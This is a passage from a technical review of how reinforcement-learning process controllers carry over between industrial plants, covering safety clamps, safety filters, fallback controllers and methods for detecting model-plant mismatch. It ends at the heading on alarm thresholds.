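When a driver suddenly presses the accelerator, a car's powertrain can twist and vibrate. Backlash, the small gap between gear teeth, makes this worse because the teeth separate and then collide. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) combines two controllers to suppress the vibration. A conventional controller, designed from a linear model, provides most of the control, and a learned policy adds a correction. During training, the simulator varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the backlash by up to 50 per cent either way.

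The researchers trained five policies from different random starting points and tested all of them on a laboratory bench without further tuning. The bench had 5 millimetres of backlash in one test and 7.5 in the other, the largest value in training. These are the tracking errors, averaged over the five policies where one was involved:

| Controller | 5 mm backlash | 7.5 mm backlash |
|---|---|---|
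| None | 0.7391 | 1.1189 |
| Learned policy alone | 0.4000 | 0.5455 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2631 | 0.3685 |
| Both together | 0.2339 | 0.3605 |

The learned policy alone transferred in that it was better than nothing, but its error was about 50 per cent larger than the conventional controller's. Adding the learned correction to the conventional controller reduced the error by 11 per cent in the first test and only 2 per cent in the second. The commanded movements also differed between the tests, so the extra backlash may not explain the smaller reduction.

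In the simulations, the correction made the error somewhat larger on ordinary plants but reduced it on unusual ones. On the plant for which the engineers designed the conventional controller, the error was 35 per cent larger with the correction. Over 100 random plants, the average error was slightly larger, at 0.70 with the correction and 0.65 without it. When every parameter was at one end of its range, the average error was 1.09 with the correction and 1.67 without it.

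The five policies gave almost identical results on the bench, with standard deviations of 0.0019 and 0.0039. This is good evidence that the training is repeatable, but all five policies ran on the same bench, so the results don't show how they would perform on another.

Yonezawa and colleagues also prove that the learned correction can't destabilise the loop, because they cap its size. Their proof assumes a fixed limit on the difference between the real plant and the model. That is reasonable for backlash, since the width of the gap is limited, but much less so for an error in the gain, whose effect grows with the size of the input. If the conventional controller were the PI rule from plant A and the new plant were plant B, the conventional part would produce growing swings by itself, and capping the learned part would not stop them.

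Xu and Tran kept the same equipment in their pendulum experiment and changed the training model. After the policy trained on the poor model failed on the real apparatus, they analysed the failure with a larger simulated test. They started the pendulum and cart from 80,979 combinations of position and speed and counted how often each policy balanced the pendulum while keeping the cart in its permitted zone. The policy trained on the poor model succeeded from 33 per cent of these starting points on that model, but from only 20 per cent on the detailed one. The policy trained on the detailed model succeeded from 57 per cent.

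These percentages are useful only for comparison because the researchers chose many of the starting points near earlier successes. An engineer with a second, better simulator could still run this kind of check before testing on the equipment.

### Cooling plants and a reactor: new weights for each site

Large buildings often have a chiller plant, which cools water and pumps it around the building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane used one learning algorithm at two such plants. Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the existing one ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other.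 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the 9 per cent site as a university campus and the other as a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

The team trained a separate network at each site on that plant's own data to predict energy use and breaches of limits, and transferred no weights between sites. Every five minutes the controller scored up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those likely to breach a limit, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The team retrained the network every day, so even within one site the savings came from a series of policies.

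Each site also needed a good deal of engineering. The controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and the team had to work out many of these with the building managers, who had never needed to write them down. At first, the network's predictions of energy use did not depend on the controller's actions. The old controller had always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so its records contained little about the effects of doing anything else. The team corrected this by selecting the network's inputs by hand and training it only on data from days when the learned controller was running, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old one.

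The algorithm and the experience did carry over. At the first site, Luo and colleagues drew up a checklist of data faults, such as stuck sensors and mismatched units, which made the work at the second site much quicker. They say that large-scale use will require less engineering at each new building.

Later work on data centres has not settled whether a controller can be moved to another plant with its weights fixed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a controller that Zhan and colleagues trained on recorded data and deployed at a working data centre, but the result comes from a single site. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms and that researchers have seen performance decline in the field as conditions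 change.

*LC-Opt* (2025) tested a policy with fixed weights in simulation. The researchers trained it on a liquid-cooled data centre with two cooling towers and five cabinets of computers, then ran it on larger ones without changing its weights. The policy kept the computers within their ideal temperature range more consistently than a standard set of rules did. Because all the data centres were simulated, the result can't show how well the policy would work on equipment that the simulator models incorrectly.

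In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated chemical reactor with a volume of 7.08 cubic metres, then continued training it on one of 6.90 cubic metres. This worked better than training a new policy from scratch. But the second reactor was only 2.5 per cent smaller, a much milder change than the one from plant A to plant B. Because the further training changed the policy's weights, the result is evidence for retraining an existing policy on a new plant, not for using it there unchanged.

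### What a few successes imply about the next plant

| Trial | Weights on the new plant | Real plants | Range of plants chosen before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eschmann and colleagues | Fixed, with a memory | 10 | Yes |
| Xing and colleagues | Fixed | 1 | No, trained on one discharge |
| Yonezawa and colleagues | Fixed, added to a conventional controller | 1, in two settings | Yes |
| Xu and Tran | Fixed | 1 | No, one model per policy |
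| Luo and colleagues | Retrained daily at each site | 2 | No |
| *LC-Opt* | Fixed | 0 | No, trained at one size |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Retrained | 0 | No, trained at one volume |

None of these trials moved fixed weights from one real process plant to another. The trial on ten quadrotors comes closest, and the sampling bound gives a rough idea of how far its success extends. If the ten were random draws from some population, the probability of failure on the next quadrotor would be at most 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, counting the oscillating ones as successes. With two plants the limit would be 78 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent would take 59 plants, all successful. EXL-50U counts as one plant regardless of how many discharges it completes.

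The researchers picked the ten quadrotors to be as different as possible. The bound therefore doesn't apply, but the evidence is arguably better, because ten nearly identical quadrotors would have been a much easier test.

A few well-chosen trials can support a stronger claim if the engineer knows what makes a plant difficult. For the example policy near its set-point, difficulty increases with the product kθ. If the policy works on a vessel where kθ is 5.6, it should also be stable on every vessel with the same form and time constant and a smaller kθ. Ten successes on vessels like plant A, where kθ is 2, would justify that conclusion for far fewer vessels.

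The trials also have to combine the differences, because the policy is stable on the gain-only plant and the delay-only plant but not on plant B. Yonezawa and colleagues tested all 256 combinations of extreme values for six physical parameters and two command levels in simulation, but on the bench they deliberately changed only the backlash.

Few owners have a spare vessel for every combination, but they can imitate some combinations on the plant they already have. If an engineer multiplies the policy's valve movements on plant A by 1.6 and delays the temperature readings it receives by two minutes, the loop behaves near the set-point as it would on plant B. Because the swings grow slowly, the trial would need most of a working day, with an operator ready to switch back to the ordinary controller. It would reproduce only the differences the engineer thought to add, but it would have revealed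 the growing swings before anyone connected the policy to plant B.

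## Limits, interlocks and safety filters around the controller

An owner who is unsure how a policy will behave on plant B can restrict what it can do there. Control engineers also put such restrictions around conventional controllers, and some hold even if the policy is useless. But the right settings usually depend on the plant, which makes redeployment harder.

### From clamps to automatic shutdown

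ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists a plant's layers of protection in the order they act. The process design and the basic control system come first, followed by an operator who responds to alarms. If the operator can't correct the problem, an automatic shutdown follows. Relief valves, spill-containment dikes and emergency services are there in case the shutdown also fails.

A learned policy is part of the basic control system, and engineers can add simple restrictions outside the network. A clamp keeps a command within a fixed range, and a rate limit caps how fast the command can change. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition holds. For example, it can keep the steam off while a circulation pump is stopped. The operator can also override the policy and return to conventional control. ENEOS Materials ran its learned controller inside rule-based limits with the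 existing alarms and interlocks active, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

The safety instrumented system, which triggers an automatic shutdown (a trip), should have its own sensor, logic and valve so that a fault in the control system can't disable it. In its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, the British safety regulator HSE expects evidence that a site has allocated its safety functions to appropriate layers.

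A penalty in the training reward discourages violations but doesn't guarantee safety at every step (*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, 2026), so it is not a layer of protection. Some networks have a hard limit built in, because their last stage restricts the output to a permitted range. That limit moves to the new plant with the weights, whether or not it suits the plant.

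*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes limits on actions, which a controller can guarantee by construction, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict. A clamp of ±5 points on the valve command holds on every plant, but its effect on the temperature differs between plants. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a safety layer blocked thermostat set-points below 17°C in an occupied house, for both the learned controller and MPC. This is a limit on an action, so it keeps the house warm only if the heating can reach the set-point.

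### Deriving limits from the hazard

Engineers base safe limits on what the equipment and material can withstand, such as a vessel's pressure rating or the temperature at which a product decomposes. They then add a margin for sensor error and for how far the process will move before a response takes effect. What the equipment and material can withstand may be the same at both plants, but the margin depends on each plant's dynamics.

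Suppose the product in both example vessels decomposes 15 points above the set-point, and the control valve sticks 20 points further open than usual. An alarm sounds 3 points above the set-point. A separate trip valve can shut off the steam, but the reading keeps rising for one dead time after it closes.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Final rise without a trip | 20 | 32 |
| Highest trip setting that keeps the rise within 15 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
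| Time between the alarm and that trip | 10 min | 80 s |
| Peak with plant A's trip setting | 15 | 19.9 |

Copying the trip setting from plant A would let plant B overshoot the hazard limit by almost 5 points. Correcting the setting leaves the operator 80 seconds to respond to the alarm, so the alarm is hardly a useful layer of protection any more. A better remedy might be a mechanical stop that keeps plant B's valve from opening more than 9.3 points beyond its usual position. The rise would then stay just under 15 points even without a trip.

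### The clamp in the example

A clamp of ±5 points around the valve's usual position keeps plant A's temperature within 5 points of its starting value, as long as nothing else disturbs it. On plant B, which has a gain of 1.6, the same clamp allows the temperature to move 8 points. Keeping it within 5 points requires a clamp of ±3.125 (5/1.6). If a plant test gives the gain as 1.6 ± 0.1, the engineer should use the highest plausible gain, 1.7, which reduces the clamp to ±2.9.

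Copying the clamp as absolute valve positions can be a much worse mistake. Suppose plant A normally runs with its valve 48 per cent open, so the clamp is 43 to 53 per cent. If plant B's higher gain holds over the whole range, its valve needs to be only 30 per cent open for the same temperature. The copied clamp would keep the valve at least 43 per cent open, making plant B at least 20 points too hot.

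A correct clamp does not stabilise the loop. Small swings never reach the clamp, so on plant B they grow just as they would without one. Once the commands exceed the clamp, it limits the valve's movement and the swings stop growing. With a clamp of ±5, the temperature then swings about 2 points either side of the set-point every 16 minutes, indefinitely. Reducing the clamp to ±3.125 reduces the swing to about 1.3 points. The product is probably safe, but the valve still moves from one limit to the other and back 90 times a day.

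The clamp can also hide the fault from other layers. Without it, the swings would eventually grow large enough to trigger an alarm set at 3 points, but the clamp keeps them below that level.

Another side effect of clamps is windup. Suppose a cold feed lowers plant B's temperature by 7 points for an hour. With a clamp of ±3.125, the valve can recover only 5 of those points, and the policy keeps accumulating the remaining error. When the feed suddenly returns to normal, the vessel is 5 points too hot, but the accumulated error holds the valve at its upper limit for about another 25 minutes. Conventional controllers avoid this by pausing the accumulation while the clamp is active. An engineer can do the same for a policy that receives the accumulated error as an input, but not for one that keeps it in internal memory.

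A rate limit prevents sudden jumps, but when the policy commands faster movement than the limit allows, the valve lags behind the command. This lag affects the loop much like extra dead time, and plant B already has too much dead time.

### How a safety filter decides

A fixed clamp must be tight enough for the worst moment, so it is often tighter than necessary. A safety filter instead checks each proposed action against the plant's current state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains the main types of filter using a plant model f, which predicts the next state from the current state x and action u.

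The state can be within its limits now and still be impossible to keep there, for example if too much steam is already on its way. A filter therefore needs a set S of states that the plant never has to leave. S lies within the limits and is control invariant:

for every x in S, some permitted u gives f(x, u) in S

A filter that always chooses such an action keeps the plant in S forever if the plant starts there and f is correct. Designers can calculate the largest possible S in advance, but the computation required on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

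**Control barrier functions.** Here the engineer describes the safe set with a function b(x) that is zero at its edge and positive inside. The filter permits an action only if

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. Among the permitted actions, it applies the one closest to what the policy proposed. For an upper limit of 5 points on the example's temperature, take b = 5 − x and α(b) = b/2. Each step may then use up at most half of the remaining distance to the limit. If the filter acts once a minute and p is the temperature it expects when the new action takes effect, the condition becomes

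G u ≤ 26.3 − 4.25 p

At the set-point, this lets the valve open by 26 points on plant A and 16 on plant B. At the 5-point limit, it allows 5 points on plant A and 3.125 on plant B, the same as the clamps.

**Predictive filters.** These don't need a formula for the safe set. They need a backup controller and a small set of states in which that controller is known to hold the plant. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe a version called model predictive shielding, which repeats four steps:

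1. Use the model to predict where the plant will be if the policy acts until the next check.
2. From that predicted state, simulate the backup controller over a fixed period.
3. Check that the plant stays within its limits throughout and finishes in the small set.
4. If it does, let the policy act. Otherwise, use the backup controller.

If the check fails, the filter can still use the backup manoeuvre that passed last time, so it always has a safe option. Another kind of predictive filter solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. Kim and colleagues note that filters of this family can be overcautious, because they check whether a backup manoeuvre would work instead of whether the policy itself would stay safe. The variant they call gatekeeper reduces this overcaution by also considering later times to switch to the backup.

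The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It therefore suits redeployment well. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again.

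*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the weaknesses of safety filters and Simplex. Filters can chatter, rapidly switching the action back and forth. Simplex limits the untrusted controller to the safe controller's certified region of attraction, which is the set of states from which the safe controller is sure to recover the plant. That region depends on the plant and its operating conditions.

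### What happens when the filter has the wrong model

The target plant's model appears as f in the barrier condition and in every prediction a predictive filter makes. It also determines which states the backup controller can recover from. Copying a filter from plant A therefore copies plant A's model, and a more permissive filter depends more on that model.

The barrier filter above can fail badly if it is moved to another plant without updating its model. If the policy always commands as much steam as the filter permits, the temperature on plant A approaches 5 points but never exceeds it. On plant B, with the filter still using plant A's gain and dead time, the temperature passes 10 points within ten minutes. With the copied clamp, it would have stopped at 8. The filter allows a large opening at first and cuts back as the measured temperature rises, but on plant B that rise comes two minutes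 later than the filter's model predicts.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured this sensitivity on a simulated car, whose tyre grip plays a role similar to a plant's gain. Their filter takes an assumed grip as input and has to keep the car on a track. They ran 30 simulations for each combination of nine true and nine assumed grip values. Whenever the assumed value was correct, the car stayed on the track in all 30 runs, and errors of about 0.1 did no harm. With a true grip of 0.92, the car left the track in 40 per cent of runs when the assumed grip was 0.2 too low and in 43 per cent when it was 0.2 too high. With an error of 0.3, the car left the track in roughly 90 per cent of runs.

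An error of 0.2 is only 22 per cent of the true grip, while plant B's gain is 60 per cent above plant A's. The failure rates don't carry over to a steam-heated vessel, but the pattern of tolerating a modest error completely and then failing abruptly probably does. Assuming too little grip was dangerous, so an engineer can't always make a filter safe by choosing a pessimistic model. The resulting commands may be wrong for the real machine.

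Robust filters allow for a range of models. Schoellig and colleagues describe versions that enforce the condition for every disturbance within a bound, or tighten the limits in the predictions to leave room for model error. Both require someone to supply a bound that is valid for plant B. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that the runtime layer uses the results of earlier testing and verification and does not itself produce more design-time evidence.

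### Limits measured on a real engine

When a model is doubtful, engineers can measure the limits on the machine itself. Bedei, Koch and colleagues did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (2025), using a single-cylinder research engine that ignites its fuel by compression. Cylinder pressure that rises too fast can damage the engine, and a bad command can make it misfire and stop. A learned policy controlled the valve timing and the gasoline and ethanol injections once per combustion cycle.

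Before training the policy, the researchers ran a program that started from safe settings and moved gradually outwards in many directions. It recorded how far it could go in each direction before the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. Because the safe range depends on how the previous cycle burned, the program kept separate limits for different kinds of cycle. Measuring these limits took 68,000 cycles. During training, a monitor compared each proposed action with the nearest measured directions and, if the action was too far out, pulled it back towards the safe starting point.

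In one group of cycles, the monitor replaced 88.5 per cent of the policy's actions early in training, 53.2 per cent after 12,500 cycles and 12.9 per cent after 27,000. In a later comparison, the trained policy exceeded the pressure-rise limit in 19 cycles, against 330 for an earlier neural-network controller. Part of that difference arose because the older controller had no means of taking the limit into account. The monitor did not fully prevent violations, because the researchers deliberately allowed some tolerance around the measured limits and combustion varies randomly from cycle to cycle.

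The measured limits applied only to conditions that the program had explored. When Bedei and colleagues wanted the policy to use much more ethanol, they had no measurements for that region, so they had to switch the monitor off. They instead retrained slowly from a policy that was already safe. Violations in the test runs fell from 159 to 4, but few plant owners would want to depend on this approach.

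On this engine, 68,000 cycles take about an hour and a half. Plant B needs about 45 minutes to settle after each change, so the same number of trials would take almost six years. Engineers can measure a few limits on a slow plant, but they need a model for most limits.

### Settings that are safe only separately

The engine program varied several settings together for good reason. Suppose the policy on plant B can also adjust the feed, and each point less feed raises the temperature by half a point. An engineer tests the steam valve alone and finds that +3.125 points gives +5 degrees of range, which is acceptable. Reducing the feed alone by 4 points gives +2, which is also acceptable. Together they give +7. The limit has to cover the combination:

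|1.6 u| + |0.5 v| ≤ 5

where v is the change in feed. Separate clamps can satisfy this too, but only if they share the 5 points between them.

A plant's inputs can interact strongly. The simulated distillation column in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) has two main inputs, the liquid returned at the top and the vapour boiled up at the bottom. Increasing both changes the product compositions little, but increasing one while decreasing the other changes the compositions a lot. Separate clamps on each input therefore describe the column's safe region poorly, and a second column with different internals could have a different safe region even if each single-input test gave similar results.

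### Why the policy's quality still matters

A safety filter can keep a learned controller safe without reducing its performance, if the filter is valid for the plant and the policy has trained with it. In simulated navigation tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trained policies behind a valid filter. The policies had no safety violations and earned at least as much reward as the alternatives. With an approximate filter, violations became much rarer but did not disappear.

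When engineers move a policy to a new plant, its safety filter may contain the wrong model, and they may have to tighten the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that robot policies learn to work with their filter, and describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. A policy trained with a clamp of ±5 may therefore work poorly with one of ±3.125, even where the tighter clamp is clearly right for the new plant.

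The fallback controller can also be wrong for the plant. If it is a PI controller copied from plant A with the same tuning as the policy, it will oscillate on plant B too, so switching to it won't help. A PI controller with a gain of 1 instead of 2.5 would be stable up to kθ = 15.7, far above plant B's 6.4. The safest choice is usually the controller that already runs plant B, since it has an operating record there.

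Even a good fallback doesn't fix a bad policy. If a Simplex monitor, without a clamp, takes over when plant B's swings reach 4 points and hands control back when they shrink to half a point, the swings need three doublings to return to 4 points. The monitor then has to take over about twice a day for as long as the policy stays in service.

Frequent demands also make the last layers of protection fail more often. Suppose a shutdown system fails to act once in every 100 demands. If the plant needs it once in ten years, it fails when needed about once in a thousand years. If a policy provokes one trip a month, the same system fails about once in eight years. Each trip also stops production and forces a restart.

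### Using interventions as evidence

When a clamp or filter changes an action, the policy has chosen something outside the limits. Engineers can easily count these changes. If the limits are right for both plants, and the clamps and filters change the policy's action in 0.1 per cent of steps on plant A but 20 per cent on plant B, the policy is probably badly suited to plant B, even if the temperature looks acceptable.

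In the clamped example, the temperature swings stay below the 3-point alarm, but the policy's commands exceed the clamp more than a fifth of the time. Similarly, the filter in the distillation study intercepted none of 120 proposals at the column's nominal operating point, but 23 and 25 out of 120 at two other operating points.

A safety filter can make a poor controller look ordinary, so *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) measures violations in simulated building heating both before and after the filter corrects the actions. One conventional rule-based controller had a violation score of 0.736 before filtering and 0.302 afterwards, so the problem is not limited to learned controllers. The study also ran controllers with the filter switched off, which would be reckless on a real plant but which an engineer can do in a simulator fitted to plant B.

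A low intervention rate is harder to interpret than a high one. In Sahin and colleagues' simulations, the filter intervened in 92 per cent of steps when it assumed the lowest grip and in 60 per cent when it assumed the highest. With the highest grip assumption, it intervened less often because it failed to detect danger, and the car left the track. A filter copied from plant A could intervene rarely on plant B for the same reason. Engineers should therefore validate the filter's model against data from plant B before they treat a low intervention rate as evidence of safety.

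The intervention rate can also vary a lot by chance. Sahin and colleagues tested their filter on a full-size car, and the rate differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives with identical settings. On plant B, a swing of 0.1 points would take about fifteen hours to reach the clamp, so a first shift without an intervention would be weak evidence.

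## Monitoring residuals for signs of mismatch

A clamp or filter changes an action only after the policy has asked for something outside the limits. Engineers can often find a problem earlier by running a model beside the plant and watching the residual (measured output minus prediction). Badwe, Shah and colleagues, in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, write it as

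e = (G − Ĝ) u + v

where e is the residual, u the input, G the plant and Ĝ the model. The last term, v, covers everything else that moves the output, such as a colder feed. The mismatch is G − Ĝ. A large residual can come from either term, so it does not prove that the model is wrong. The converse holds too: *Contingency Detection Integrated Model Predictive Control for Resilient Load Frequency Control* (2026) points out that in a power grid whose dynamics have changed, the prediction error can be large without any disturbance in the load.

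### The residual on plant B

Suppose a model of plant A runs alongside plant B and someone opens the valve by 1 point. The table shows the residual, in points, for plant B and, for comparison, the gain-only and delay-only plants.

| Time after the step | Gain-only plant | Delay-only plant | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | +0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 10 min | +0.33 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Final | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

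Between the second and fourth minutes, the model predicts warming that has not yet started on plant B, so the residual falls to −0.18. The delay-only plant has the same dip and the gain-only plant has none, so the dip comes from the dead time. B's higher gain then raises the residual, which crosses zero after about 6.6 minutes and settles at +0.6. This final value equals the gain error, because dead time delays the response without changing its final size. A longer time constant can also cause an early dip, but the reading then starts to move on time and climbs more slowly.

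An engineer who checked the residual only once, between the sixth and seventh minutes, would find it close to zero even though the policy is unstable on that plant.

The pattern is this clear only if nothing else changes. If the feed warms enough to raise the temperature by 0.6 points, the residual ends at +0.6 even with a perfect model. Closing the valve again distinguishes the two causes, because a residual caused by a gain error disappears while one caused by warmer feed stays. The step also has to be large relative to the random error in each reading. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as on the third vessel, a 1-point step is too small, but a 5-point step makes the three residuals on plant B −0.9, +0.9 and +3.

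### Finding which part of a model is wrong

An industrial MPC controller may contain dozens of small models, one for each input-output pair. Retesting them all would mean losing a lot of production, so it helps to know which ones are wrong. Correlating every residual with every input in the plant's ordinary records can't reliably identify them, because feedback creates misleading correlations in two ways. First, when cold feed cools a vessel, the residual turns negative and the controller opens the steam valve, so the residual is correlated with the valve position even if the model is perfect. Second, a controller with several inputs tends to move them together, so a residual caused by one input's faulty model can also correlate with inputs whose models are correct.

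Badwe and colleagues presented a way round both problems in 2008, based on partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after removing the influence of others. It has five steps:

1. Choose a period with enough set-point changes.
2. Fit a model of how the set-points move each input, and keep only that part of the input's movement. Disturbances are unrelated to the set-points, so this removes their effect on the input.
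3. From what remains of the input under test, subtract whatever the other inputs predict.
4. From the residual, also subtract whatever those other inputs predict.
5. Correlate the two remainders at a range of time lags. A clear correlation means that the model for this input and output is wrong.

A t-test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce such a large correlation.

The first step is essential. Without set-point changes, the relation between residual and input in the control structure that Badwe and colleagues analyse depends only on the controller, regardless of the mismatch. They argue that this rarely matters in practice, because a higher layer of software regularly sends an MPC controller new set-points. But a single vessel that stays at one temperature all year has no such layer.

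In the first simulation, a controller with three working inputs and three outputs ran for one day. The model's gains from the first input to two of the outputs were 50 per cent too low. The partial correlations for those two pairs were 0.38 and 0.40, and no other exceeded 0.08. Ordinary correlation would have misled the engineer, because its strongest values, −0.88 and −0.87, were for the third input, whose models were correct. Partial correlation also identified the right pairs when the error was two minutes of dead time. In a second simulation, of a column that splits heavy oil, it identified the one model with a 50 per cent gain error, even though nearly every other model had a 10 per cent error.

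The most convincing case comes from a working kerosene desulphurisation unit at Suncor's oil sands plant in Alberta, where the performance of a model predictive controller had deteriorated considerably since late 2006. Ordinary correlations flagged many of the controller's models, but partial correlations flagged only two. A separate team refitted the models from the same data and reached the same conclusion. The gains in those two models had the wrong sign, so the controller predicted that the outputs would move in the opposite direction from the one they took. The unit's operation had changed a great deal in the two years since commissioning.

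Olivier and Craig applied the method to their simulated ore mill in five-hour runs. It found no mismatch when the model was correct. It correctly located the error when they raised one of the plant's gains by 50 per cent, and when they made two of its time constants 30 per cent longer than the model's. But to get enough movement in the data, they had to raise the set-point for the mill's load from 45 to 50 per cent. They concede that this is unrealistic, since operators hold the load at the value that gives the highest throughput.

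A partial correlation identifies which pair has an error, but not what kind of error it is. The mill's load behaves almost like a tank filling, so over five hours a longer time constant looks much like a lower gain. *Learning Multi-Frequency Partial Correlation Graphs* (2023) suggests calculating the correlations separately for slow and fast movements. On plant B, the gain error would dominate the slow movements, while the dead-time error would show up only in faster ones.

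### Other methods for routine data

Kano and colleagues treat mismatch detection as variable selection. They try to explain each residual with input values from the previous 40 sampling intervals, adding or removing one value at a time according to a statistical test. With enough data, this also selects inputs whose models have trivial errors, so they repeat the selection while adding more and more artificial noise to the recorded residuals. Only inputs with serious mismatch are still selected, and a score combines how many of the past values remain with how much noise was added.

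On 700 minutes of data from a simulated distillation column, the two models with large gain errors scored 5.15 and 0.93, and the other four scored 0.03 or less. Errors in a simulated reactor were harder to locate. The model from coolant flow to reactor temperature had a gain 20 per cent too high and correctly received a high score, 23.2. But coolant temperature scored 11.6 for the same output, probably because the controller had adjusted the flow whenever the coolant temperature changed, which gave the two a correlation of 0.97. Coolant temperature also scored 14.0 for the volume of liquid in the reactor, although the model treats the two as unrelated. When two inputs always move together, no analysis of the records can reliably separate their effects.

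Neither of these methods estimates the size of the error, but *A Novel Plant-Model Mismatch Estimation Method for Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Baldea and colleagues, 2015) does so using autocovariance, a measure of how strongly a signal's values at different times vary together. Wang and colleagues derive formulas for the autocovariance that each possible mismatch would produce in the inputs and outputs, then solve for the mismatch that fits the recorded data. Simkoff, Wang and colleagues, in *Autocovariance-Based Model Mismatch Diagnosis for MPC with State Estimation*, extend this to controllers that estimate the plant's state from noisy measurements. Because the derivation requires a formula for the whole loop, including the controller, Wang and colleagues assume that the set of limits restricting the MPC controller stays the same. A learned policy has a comparable formula only while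 it remains within one linear piece.

A change in the disturbances can look like a change in the plant. *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection with Support Vector Machines*, by Lu, Gopaluni and colleagues, describes a method for distinguishing them. Every five minutes, the method fits one model of the plant and one of the noise to the previous two hours of data. A classifier draws a boundary around estimates from a period without mismatch, and an alarm sounds when at least 95 per cent of the estimates from the last two hours fall outside it. In a 15-hour simulation of a paper machine without any set-point change, the character of the noise changed after 7 hours and the plant's gain doubled after 11. The noise alarm responded to the first change and the plant alarm only to the second.

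This is impressive for data without deliberate excitation, but the method requires the dead time in advance, and dead time is one of the two things that differ on plant B. The method also requires a period without mismatch, which a newly connected plant cannot provide. If the engineers used plant B's first three hours as that period, the classifier would treat plant B's response as normal. It could then detect later changes in plant B, but not the existing difference between B and A.

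Engineers who can inject a test signal have more options. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. They added a small random signal to one set-point and measured how three variables responded over ten hours, repeating this ten times in each condition. In one condition the plant lost a feed, but the controllers compensated so well that the responses of reactor pressure and the cooling valve stayed within their normal bands. A joint test on all three responses did detect the change. The test correctly found no difference when only the cooling water's temperature had changed, because that disturbance did not change the plant's dynamics.

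The second result comes from a test that compares the variation between two groups of runs with the variation within them. Two groups from identical plants should give a ratio near 1. The published ratio of 0.10 may be a little too good, possibly because both groups used the same simulated noise. On a real plant, the method would also need 100 hours of testing in each condition.

### Starting from poor performance

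Badwe and colleagues intend their method for use after someone has noticed that control has got worse. Detecting this is the task of control performance assessment. Its classic measure, the Harris index, compares the variance of the output with the lowest variance any controller could achieve on that plant. A fair comparison between plants needs a benchmark like this, because no controller can correct a disturbance before the dead time has passed, and plant B has twice as much dead time as plant A. However, the index applies only to a single loop on an unchanging plant, with no limits active (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, 2026).

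Their alternative is to compare the controller's performance with its own record from periods of good operation. In a detailed simulation of a district heating network, they calculated the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand for every 12-hour window. Windows from 35 days of good operation provided the baseline. They then measured each new window's distance from the baseline average, accounting for how the eight figures usually vary together. Without heat demand, an ordinary cold week could look like a fault. If the distance stayed above a threshold for three days, the system began to retune the controller, and if that failed, it refitted the model. The method detected both a one-degree offset in the supply temperature and shifts in demand to levels outside the model's training data.

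A policy that has just been moved to plant B has no record of good performance there to use as a baseline. Its record at plant A is a doubtful substitute because efficiency and cost depend on the equipment. The existing controller's record at plant B is a better baseline.

Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, use an even simpler signal, the average square of the output. They study a controller that cancels everything predictable in the output, so only random noise remains. If the plant changes and the old controller no longer suits it, the average usually rises above the noise level, and their detector raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold. The detector misses changes that leave the ideal controller the same, but these are harmless as long as that controller stays in use.

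The detection delay has a proven bound, including for some changes that make the loop unstable, but the bound is very loose for a slow process. Suppose there is one reading a minute, no output exceeds three standard deviations of the noise, and the change doubles the output's mean square. For a horizon of ten million readings and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the basic version of the formula requires about 1.5 million readings, or nearly three years. A much shorter window would probably work in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

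### Choosing the alarm threshold

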